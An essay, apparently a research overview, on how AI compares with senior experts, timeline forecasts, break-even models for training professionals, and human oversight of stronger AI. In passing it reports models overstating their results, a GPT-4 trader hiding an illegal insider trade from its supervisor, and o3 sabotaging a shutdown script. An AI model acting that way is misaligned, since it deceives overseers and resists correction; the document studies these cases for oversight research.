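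By that measure, AI passed the average experienced professional within about six months. But each task comes with a full brief and ends with a single document. A slightly worse memo and a ruinous one also count as the same loss, so the score measures average quality and reveals little about reliability. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval's fields were selected by their share of the economy and not by where advanced AI will matter most. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November 2026 despite doing badly at software engineering, which shows that the best model overall may be weak in a particular field. But the ranking only compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any of them has surpassed a senior expert.

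AI models' results look worse when an employer grades them. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas a senior researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

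Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met its standard for employees. The test is somewhat biased against AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the test however many tasks it takes over.

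### How long a task AI can handle

Most of these tasks would take a person hours or days, but a senior post lasts for years. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most widely used measure of how AI performs as tasks get longer. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software. For each model, they then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

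In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also found it doubling about every 3.6 months. In the paper's direct comparisons on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people.

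The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR has systematically misjudged how long people take. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but METR's own rough correction for noise in the human times, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%.

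Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it looked, and later gains on longer tasks deserve more credit.

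The more important problem for the overtaking date is that succeeding half the time is a strange standard for a senior expert. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite objection, that people fail at long tasks too, so models should be compared with how often people succeed at the same work. That comparison fits the definition of overtaking better than any fixed percentage, but the human data are poor. METR has given them little weight because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, unlike a partner whose client is waiting.

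A gap also appears when AI works outside benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its agents finish research tasks from its staff without further help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Some of the rise may have come from staff learning what to delegate. Even in October, the agents failed at more than half of these tasks, which are much shorter than 27 hours.

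Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability, and some of the tasks that staff delegated may have been impossible for anyone. But only a very large error would close the gap. Real tasks depend on half-stated aims and knowledge of the project, and a benchmark has to remove most of that so that a computer can mark the result.

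AI agents' ability is also uneven inside OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. In September the company had announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's October figures show that being able to do such a task is far from doing it dependably, so the word "intern" seems about right.

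### Judgment

The length of a task is only part of what makes senior work hard. Senior experts also decide which problems deserve the effort and whether a result can be trusted, and the evidence on these judgements is much less favourable to AI. METR's November tests included some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

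Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so they had less to invent.

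The overstatement is perhaps more worrying than the low scores, because a senior expert who fails is expected to notice. But the test is a harsh comparison with senior experts. Epoch chose a human method that had worked, while most researchers who try to invent a better training method also fail, and nobody gave a group of them the same budget and deadline. The result shows that these models were well below the best human work, which is a higher bar than a typical senior researcher's work.

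Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and had the papers' authors judge the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two projects is a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, research is normally judged this way, and the agents did a junior researcher's work well but failed at the work that a senior researcher is needed for.

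*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested one part of judgment, choosing between research proposals. It used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models. Although they were better than the earlier models at almost everything else, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

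A test that scores AI on how often it agrees with experts could never show that AI had surpassed them, because a model with better taste would lose marks wherever it disagreed. A fairer test would be to fund both the experts' choices and the model's and compare how the research turned out, but that would take years. Still, a model with better taste should agree with experts about the easy pairs, and scores near 50% give no sign of that. All of this evidence also comes from the field of AI research, so we don't know whether AI is equally weak at, say, deciding which lawsuits to settle.

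### What the mathematical proofs show

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond most senior experts. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In December Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Clever retrieval or luck on an exam can't explain these results, and they refute the general claim that AI can't have original ideas.

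DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, explains why mathematics came first. The problem, the attempted solutions and the decisive check can all exist inside a computer, so each attempt can inform the next without waiting for an experiment. A table of the largest known networks of certain kinds shows how fast such a field can move. Between January and early October 2026, people replaced records in the table 192 times and improved 80 of its 126 entries. This burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, though the table can't prove that AI was responsible.

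The same process makes unreliability less of a problem. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. If each group settled one problem, the model failed at roughly nine problems in ten. In mathematics that is still a very good result, because a proof checker can discard the failures and the correct proofs stay useful. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a surgeon. Where the checking was incomplete, errors got through. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, and revised fourteen others.

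So the proofs are strong evidence about work whose results are easy to check, and weaker evidence about the rest. AI is also improving fastest at checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to other tasks. In these two fields a computer can grade millions of practice answers, which lets developers train models by trial and error. Nobody can grade millions of choices of research direction if the value of each becomes clear only after five years.

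Judgment may not stay human. DeBardeleben raises the objection that choosing and checking also involve reasoning, so more capable AI should get better at them too. He argues that AI would still lack what reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk. Some researchers at OpenAI have similar doubts about their own position. They still complain about the agents' research judgment, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

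### Field by field

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking experts, though only in part of their job. AI is now better than nearly all professionals at proving or refuting a precise statement. Senior mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which statements are worth proving, and no comparable test covers that work. Something similar has happened with programming and optimisation problems that have a clear specification and an automatic check.

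AI has partly surpassed senior experts in software engineering as a whole and in AI research, where agents do much of the work but people still decide what to build and what to believe. The same is true of diagnosis. AI beat senior physicians at diagnosing from written records in a good study, but a physician also has to get the facts from the patient. In law and the desk work of engineering, AI often produces documents as good as an experienced professional's. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. He adds that most jobs involve much more than such tasks.

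AI's performance on the rest of a senior expert's work is largely unmeasured. No published study seems to compare AI working alone against senior surgeons over a full range of operations, against trial lawyers in court, or against engineers responsible for a bridge from design to repair. In experimental science, people have to judge whether an instrument is working normally and whether a specimen is typical, and DeBardeleben argues that this judgment is hard to separate from doing the experiment.

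Nobody appears to have measured a year of senior work in any field, partly because of the cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If each task took a working year of 2,000 hours, the study would need 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million at the same hourly rate. It would also take so long that the models being tested would be obsolete before the people finished.

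Rare cases need even more data. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a disastrous error less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital would have to see it handle about 30,000 cases in a row without such an error. A large hospital system could collect that many by running the AI silently alongside its doctors and comparing their decisions afterwards. The system would need senior experts to make the decisions the AI is compared against, and to judge who was right when the two disagreed.

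## How the answer depends on when AI overtakes experts

Nobody has tested AI against a full year of senior work, so test results can't show when AI will overtake senior experts. People planning a career or a training programme have to rely on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of ability. As of late 2026, the main estimates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. How much that disagreement matters depends on what training costs, what an expert is worth, and what a trained person can still do once AI is better.

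### What the forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their answers from April and May. AI Impacts put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November.

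| Forecasters | What AI has to do | Even chance by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform humans at every task, unaided | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
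| AI researchers, 2023 | Be able to take over every occupation completely | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | About 2028 | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

The panel's experts think there is an 80% chance that AI will meet the definition before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s rather than 2050.

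None of these definitions identifies when AI would overtake experts in a single profession. AI could overtake lawyers years before it beats professionals in every other desk occupation, which would make the panel's date too late for law. The date could also be too early, because the panel's definition allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and those may be the ones that clients bring to a senior partner. A well-known question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, requires robotic skills that lawyers don't need and leaves out the ability to manage long projects, which is part of their work.

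The answers also depend heavily on wording. If machines could beat people at every task, they could presumably take over every occupation, yet the same researchers put the two events 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the weaknesses of expert surveys and warns that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it. The researchers' median for machines outperforming humans had been 2060 only a year earlier.

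Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

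This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, especially as the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. But it doesn't justify adopting the earliest dates, because Todd's comparison mostly covers benchmarks and company revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

The case for 2028 depends heavily on one estimate. METR judged that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by now below 4%. Simple extrapolations from there suggest that between July 2027 and mid-2028, an AI will do AI research so well that a company would choose it over the best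 human researchers working without AI. The group expects such a system to speed up all later AI progress.

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace. Some of the extrapolations use employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose, though it urges companies to pause. If they did, AI would overtake experts later, and training would become a better investment.

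Forecasts this sensitive to new evidence can change quickly. Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats top experts was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November, and is now probably 2028 or a little later. So a student who entered medical school in autumn 2025 has seen the forecast move two years later and then about seven years earlier. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved more steadily. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

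People's expectations also depend on where they work. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American workers and Anthropic's staff how much of their present job AI could do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, compared with only 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about AI, but many of them also do the kind of work at which it is improving fastest, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

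Someone who starts training in 2026 will reach senior work between 2033 and 2039 in most of the professions discussed here. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will probably overtake the desk professions before that person is halfway through training, but if the panel is right, the trainee can expect about twenty years of senior work first.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose training someone costs c a year for L = 10 years, net of any useful work the trainee does. The expert then adds V a year more than they would have in another job, for N = 30 years. Society discounts the future at r = 3% a year. AI has the same chance of overtaking the profession each year, set by a hazard rate h. When it does, training stops at once and V falls to zero.

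A cost or benefit t years away then counts for e^(−kt), where k = r + h, because society discounts it and because it arises only if AI has not yet overtaken. Adding up the costs over the first ten years and the benefits over the next thirty, training pays when

V/c > (1 − e^(−kL)) / (e^(−kL) − e^(−k(L+N)))

If the median date for AI overtaking experts is five years away, the hazard is about 14% a year, which makes k about 0.17. The costs then total 4.8c and the benefits only 1.1V, so V has to be 4.4 times c for the benefits to match the costs.

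| Median time until AI overtakes | Chance of finishing training first | V/c needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.6 |
| 20 years | 71% | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 50% | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 25% | 4.4 |
| 3 years | 10% | 12.6 |

The requirement is nearly the same whether the median is 20 years away or "never", but it rises steeply once the median is shorter than the training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert who cost $100,000 a year to train adds $300,000 a year, so V is 3c. Training then pays if the median is more than about six and a half years away, or later than about the middle of 2033. Expecting AI to overtake experts in 2045 rather than 2060 is therefore no reason to disagree about medical school places.

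It would be a mistake, though, to rely on this formula using only a median. If we treat the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues and the expert panel as medians of one year and 31 years, someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right has an overall median of under four years. With that median and a constant hazard, the formula requires V to be nearly 8 times c for training to be worthwhile. But if the calculation keeps the two forecasts separate, V only has to be about equal to c. This is because training stops after a year or two and wastes little if the early forecast is right, while the expert has most of a career ahead if the late one is right. A forecaster who is unsure which is right should therefore probably support training, even while thinking that AI will more likely than not overtake experts within four years.

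### What an expert is worth afterwards

In the model so far, a trained expert is worth nothing once AI overtakes human experts. But people might still want human experts to oversee AI, answer for its decisions, or take over when it fails. The residual value, w, is how much a trained expert is still worth each year after AI overtakes them.

Now suppose that trainees finish their training even if AI overtakes experts first. Ten years of training cost 8.6c in present value. With a median of five years until AI overtakes experts, the senior work done before then is worth 1.1V on average, or 3.3c if V is 3c. The remaining 5.4c must be recovered from the expert's residual value after AI overtakes. The expert can expect the equivalent of 13.6 years of that value after discounting, so training covers its cost once w is about 0.4c. This is 13% of V, or $40,000 a year for an expert who added $300,000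 a year before AI overtook.

With a three-year median, w has to be at least 18% of V to justify continued training. If AI overtook every expert tomorrow, it would have to be just under 20%, so shortening an already short timeline changes the threshold little. On these figures, someone who thinks trained humans will keep a fifth of their present value should favor training them whatever the forecasts, while someone who expects them to keep 5% should favor stopping if the median is five years. These two people could agree about AI's progress and still disagree about medical schools because they differ on how much value trained humans will keep.

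The calculation applies to training one more expert, and residual value surely falls as the number of experts grows. Even after AI overtakes radiologists, a country might badly need its first thousand human ones and have no use for the thirty-thousandth. In that case it should train far fewer radiologists, but still some.

The model is also too simple in several ways that affect the answer:

- AI may make experts more productive for years before it overtakes them, which would raise V, or it may take over their easier cases and lower it.
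- A profession that trains fewer people makes each remaining expert more valuable.
- A field has no single overtaking date if AI can read scans long before it can perform surgery.
- Hospitals and courts may take years to let AI work alone.
- Training may not always take ten years.

### The cost of being wrong

People who want to keep training experts often argue that stopping by mistake would be worse than continuing by mistake. To test this with the same figures, suppose that AI overtakes experts either early, in 2031, or late enough for a student who starts now to work a full career. Suppose also that V is again 3c, with no residual value.

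| | AI overtakes in 2031 | AI does not overtake during the career |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Lose 4.6c if training stops in 2031, 8.6c if trainees finish | Gain 35c |
| Do not train | Lose nothing | Miss the gain of 35c |

Here, the loss from stopping training by mistake is about four times as large as the loss from continuing by mistake, and more than seven times as large if trainees can leave in 2031. Continuing to train is therefore the better choice if the chance that AI overtakes experts late is at least 20%, or at least 12% if trainees can leave.

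The claim fails under other assumptions. If an expert adds only c a year, a full career yields a net gain of 6c, so training someone unnecessarily becomes the more expensive mistake. AI also has to overtake experts quite late. If it does so in 2041, the trainee has had only five years of senior work, and the gain is under 2c. So the claim holds for professions whose experts are worth much more than they cost to train, provided AI has a fair chance of taking decades to overtake them.

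The table leaves out how hard it is for a whole profession to restart training. Suppose a profession has ten-year training, 30-year senior careers and evenly spread ages, and admits nobody after 2026. People already in training keep it at full strength until 2036. If it reopens admissions that year, its first new seniors arrive in 2046, by which time a third of the old ones have retired. If it reopens in 2046, two-thirds will have retired before the first replacements qualify. The remaining seniors then have to teach a larger intake while covering for retired colleagues. If admissions stay closed, by 2066 nobody will be left to pass on the profession's tacit knowledge. Closing a programme that has proved unnecessary takes far less time, though teaching hospitals and universities may resist.

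But even if AI has not overtaken experts by 2040, it will probably be much better than it is now. It could do a large part of the missing experts' work and help to teach their replacements. That makes 35c an overestimate, perhaps a large one, of what a country would lose by stopping training.

Patients and clients share the benefit if experts turn out to be needed, but if they aren't, the trainees have lost much of their twenties, and many will have debts for a qualification that nobody wants. With a five-year median, this happens to three in four of those who start. Trainees can't insure each other against it because AI would overtake a whole year's intake at once. A government that trains people as a precaution should at least tell them that it is asking them to take a risk for everyone else.

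### Training in stages

Much of the loss from continuing training by mistake comes from being unable to stop. If the median time until AI overtakes experts is five years and training has no residual value, V must be 4.4c to break even if trainees leave when AI overtakes, and 7.9c if they all finish. If V is only 3c, the expected loss is 1.6c with the right to stop and 5.4c without it.

A hospital that admits residents in 2027 gains what economists call an option, the chance to do something later without having to. It can have specialists in the 2030s, but it can decide each year whether to keep paying for their training. The option is worth most when forecasts change quickly, as they do now. A student who takes on the full cost of a ten-year course at the start has much less of this flexibility.

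A training programme keeps more of the option's value if each stage is useful on its own. Someone who leaves after four years should have a qualification that another employer wants. Schools and employers could also review the next intake every year or two without dismissing people already in training, because the case for finishing gets stronger as trainees near the end. With a five-year median, training someone who is ten years from senior work is worthwhile only if V is at least 4.4c. For someone two years away, the threshold is only 0.4c because most of the cost has already been paid.

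The mathematician David Bessis gives similar advice for other reasons. His *Letter to a PhD student* answers a doctoral student close to finishing who had asked whether the work was pointless if AI would soon do all intellectual labour. Bessis replied that the student should certainly finish, but that this was no reason to look for an academic post afterwards. He thinks mastering technique changes how a person thinks, which stays useful even if machines take over the technique, much as art students still copy old masters. He is in effect claiming that residual value is high, and he admits that he is generalising from his own career.

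Faster training would help even more than the right to stop. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the software engineer Kent Beck describes a junior developer as a bet, in which the employer pays now for productivity later and may lose the junior first. If 20% of juniors leave each year and juniors take 24 months to become profitable, 36% leave before reaching that point. If they take nine months, only 15% do. Beck thinks juniors can become profitable in nine months when they use AI to explore alternatives and employers manage them "for learning, not production".

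Beck was writing about people leaving their jobs, but AI overtaking a profession affects the calculation in the same way. If the median time until AI overtakes experts is five years, cutting training from ten years to five lowers the required V from 4.4c to 1.3c. This reduces V by more than moving the median from five years to ten would. A profession can't do much about AI's progress, but it may be able to shorten its training.

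Whether it can is uncertain. Beck based his nine-month estimate on watching juniors who use AI well, without a measured comparison, and he sells coaching on the subject. The estimate also covers only the time until a developer becomes profitable, which is far short of senior. One of his readers objected that AI can teach someone to use a software library but often gets the structure of a program wrong, and that only an experienced developer notices. If the reader is right, AI shortens only the early part of training, not the slow part that follows.

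### The same question for one career

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to start a PhD when AI might transform their field before they finish. The best-known case for not worrying too much is *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023), by Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours. The median forecast on Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the site defined it, was July 2027, which seems to leave no time for a six-year PhD.

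Lawsen pointed out that the same forecasters saw a 41% chance of AGI arriving after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91 of its value, or 45%. A PhD that made someone a bit more than twice as effective would therefore be worth the delay. He then argued for trusting the forecast less and spreading the probability more widely, which weakens the case for planning around any single date. Treating a PhD as six years of delay also overstates the loss, because students publish research and people who go straight into a job spend their first years learning too. How well a person suits a particular PhD can easily matter more than all these considerations.

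One reader agreed with Lawsen about medians but not about the conclusion. The reader argued that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should do PhDs, so the standard of personal fit should rise. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Lawsen wrote, because he was advising individuals and doubted that anyone should plan how many people a field sends into each path.

Another reader thought the calculation badly understated the urgency. The reader argued that AI safety was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so an extra year of work now might be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work ten years from now. The reader also argued that people could do more good if AI came soon, so someone who thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely might put 70% of their effort into short timelines. Lawsen replied that later work is better informed, and that experienced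 researchers become more useful as a field fills with beginners. He also made the residual value argument, that work done after AGI would still be worth something.

The argument from urgency is strong for a small field trying to solve a problem before a deadline, but much weaker for medicine, where treating a patient in 2040 does as much good as treating one in 2027.

Lawsen also noted that dropping out of a PhD is easier than dropping in, which favours starting one. But he saw that people who learn timelines are short because AGI has arrived can no longer change plans, whereas people who learn that AI is slow still have time to react. This is a reason to act as if timelines were short, though a weaker one for a profession than for an individual. A student who skips training and finds in 2032 that AI is slow can still enrol, but patients would have to wait until about 2042 for the expert.

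Todd gave similar advice in an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May. He described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress, and argued that not everybody needs to base their plans on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can influence events now, while a new graduate has little influence yet and may gain more by building skills. Todd also warned against giving up a good career too early. He argued that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber merely because AI will take longer to learn plumbing, since consultants earn much more and the gap may take many years to close. He would look for office work that relies on management or social skills, and change course as different skills become valuable.

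If students with different prospects bet on different dates for AI overtaking experts, a profession gets some unplanned protection, because a few will always bet on a late date. But students see the same forecasts and the same predictions from famous people. In a year when most of them believe AI will overtake experts in 2028, too few may apply to the courses that matter most if it happens later.

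## Whether less capable humans can oversee more capable AI

If AI overtakes a profession early, training a new expert is worthwhile only if that person stays useful afterwards. People most often propose that such experts oversee the AI. The argument is that AI can make mistakes or pursue an aim nobody wanted, and that noticing this takes expertise, which requires years of training. A society that wants oversight would therefore have to keep training experts.

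Those who argue this way want meaningful oversight, which is review by someone who can notice an AI's errors and has the authority to stop or correct it. But once AI surpasses senior experts, any human reviewer will be worse at the work than the system under review, and it isn't obvious how many of its errors they could notice.

The safest part of the argument is its premise that AI can go wrong. AI makes ordinary mistakes, and there is some evidence that it can also pursue the wrong aim. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated firm, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. In a later test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Researchers staged these tests with models that are now old, so we can't infer much about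 current systems from the percentages. But concealment is harder for a reviewer to catch than a mistake, because the output looks as it should.

The case that somebody has to notice an AI's errors is stronger than the case that a human expert has to. Anyone can notice some errors from their results, as when software crashes, though often too late. Another AI might also notice errors. And learning to check work may take less time than learning to do it, though nobody seems to have trained one group of doctors only to check AI and compared them with doctors trained in the usual way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, so researchers know little about how people oversee AI at work.

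### Checking a proof and checking a treatment plan

How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the task. If a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against the rules of logic, so even someone who could never have found the proof can rely on it. A person only has to check that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

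A treatment plan has no such checker. Suppose 75% of patients survive five years on one plan and 70% on another. A trial would need to follow about 1,250 patients in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One patient's outcome reveals very little, since nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan. A reviewer can still spot some faults immediately, such as a dose ten times too high or a drug the patient is allergic to, but she can judge the overall strategy only from experience. If the AI is usually better at strategy, her disagreement is weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

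Catalini and colleagues call these two situations easy and shaky verification. Their examples of shaky verification include thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could check for long-term harm, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash. AI may take longer to overtake experts in such work, but it can produce convincing plans long before it can produce good ones.

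Even easy checks don't always happen. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites a field report on 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, although three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Any of them could have looked up the references. Cao's explanation is that evaluators inspect work only when

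g × D ≥ v

where v is the cost of an inspection, D is how much more genuine work is worth than an imitation, and g, from 0 to 1, is how reliably the inspection tells them apart. If an inspection costs $100 and D is $1,000, reviewers will stop once g falls below 10%. Cao is concerned with telling the products of long human learning from cheap imitations, but the same reasoning applies to looking for errors. As AI's errors become rarer and subtler, each hour of checking finds fewer of them, and employers have less reason to pay for it.

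### Experiments up to 2024

In the 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the consultants who did about 19 points worse with AI trusted it too much on a task it couldn't do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the reverse, that physicians gained almost nothing from access to an AI that did much better than they did on the same cases. The researchers randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

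The physicians may not have known how to question the model well, an explanation that *From Tool to Teammate* recounts. Doctors can gain from the same system on other work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing five written cases than those with conventional resources alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest survey of such experiments. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

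The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's tests, which used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
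|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 cases. In the hotel review task, they wrongly overrode the AI more often than they corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The consultants are an exception, since they followed the AI even though they were better than it at that task.

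This weakens the oversight argument, since after the overtaking date every case is like the hotel reviews. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference either. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting a weaker human make the final decision, but little evidence about other ways of using one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a related result for yes-or-no decisions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Even if a person and an AI both give accurate probabilities, any fixed rule for combining them will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it almost always defers to the same one. For example, siding with whichever is more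 confident fails badly if the more confident one tends to be wrong when they disagree. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule can still work well where somebody has measured how the person's errors and the AI's are related.

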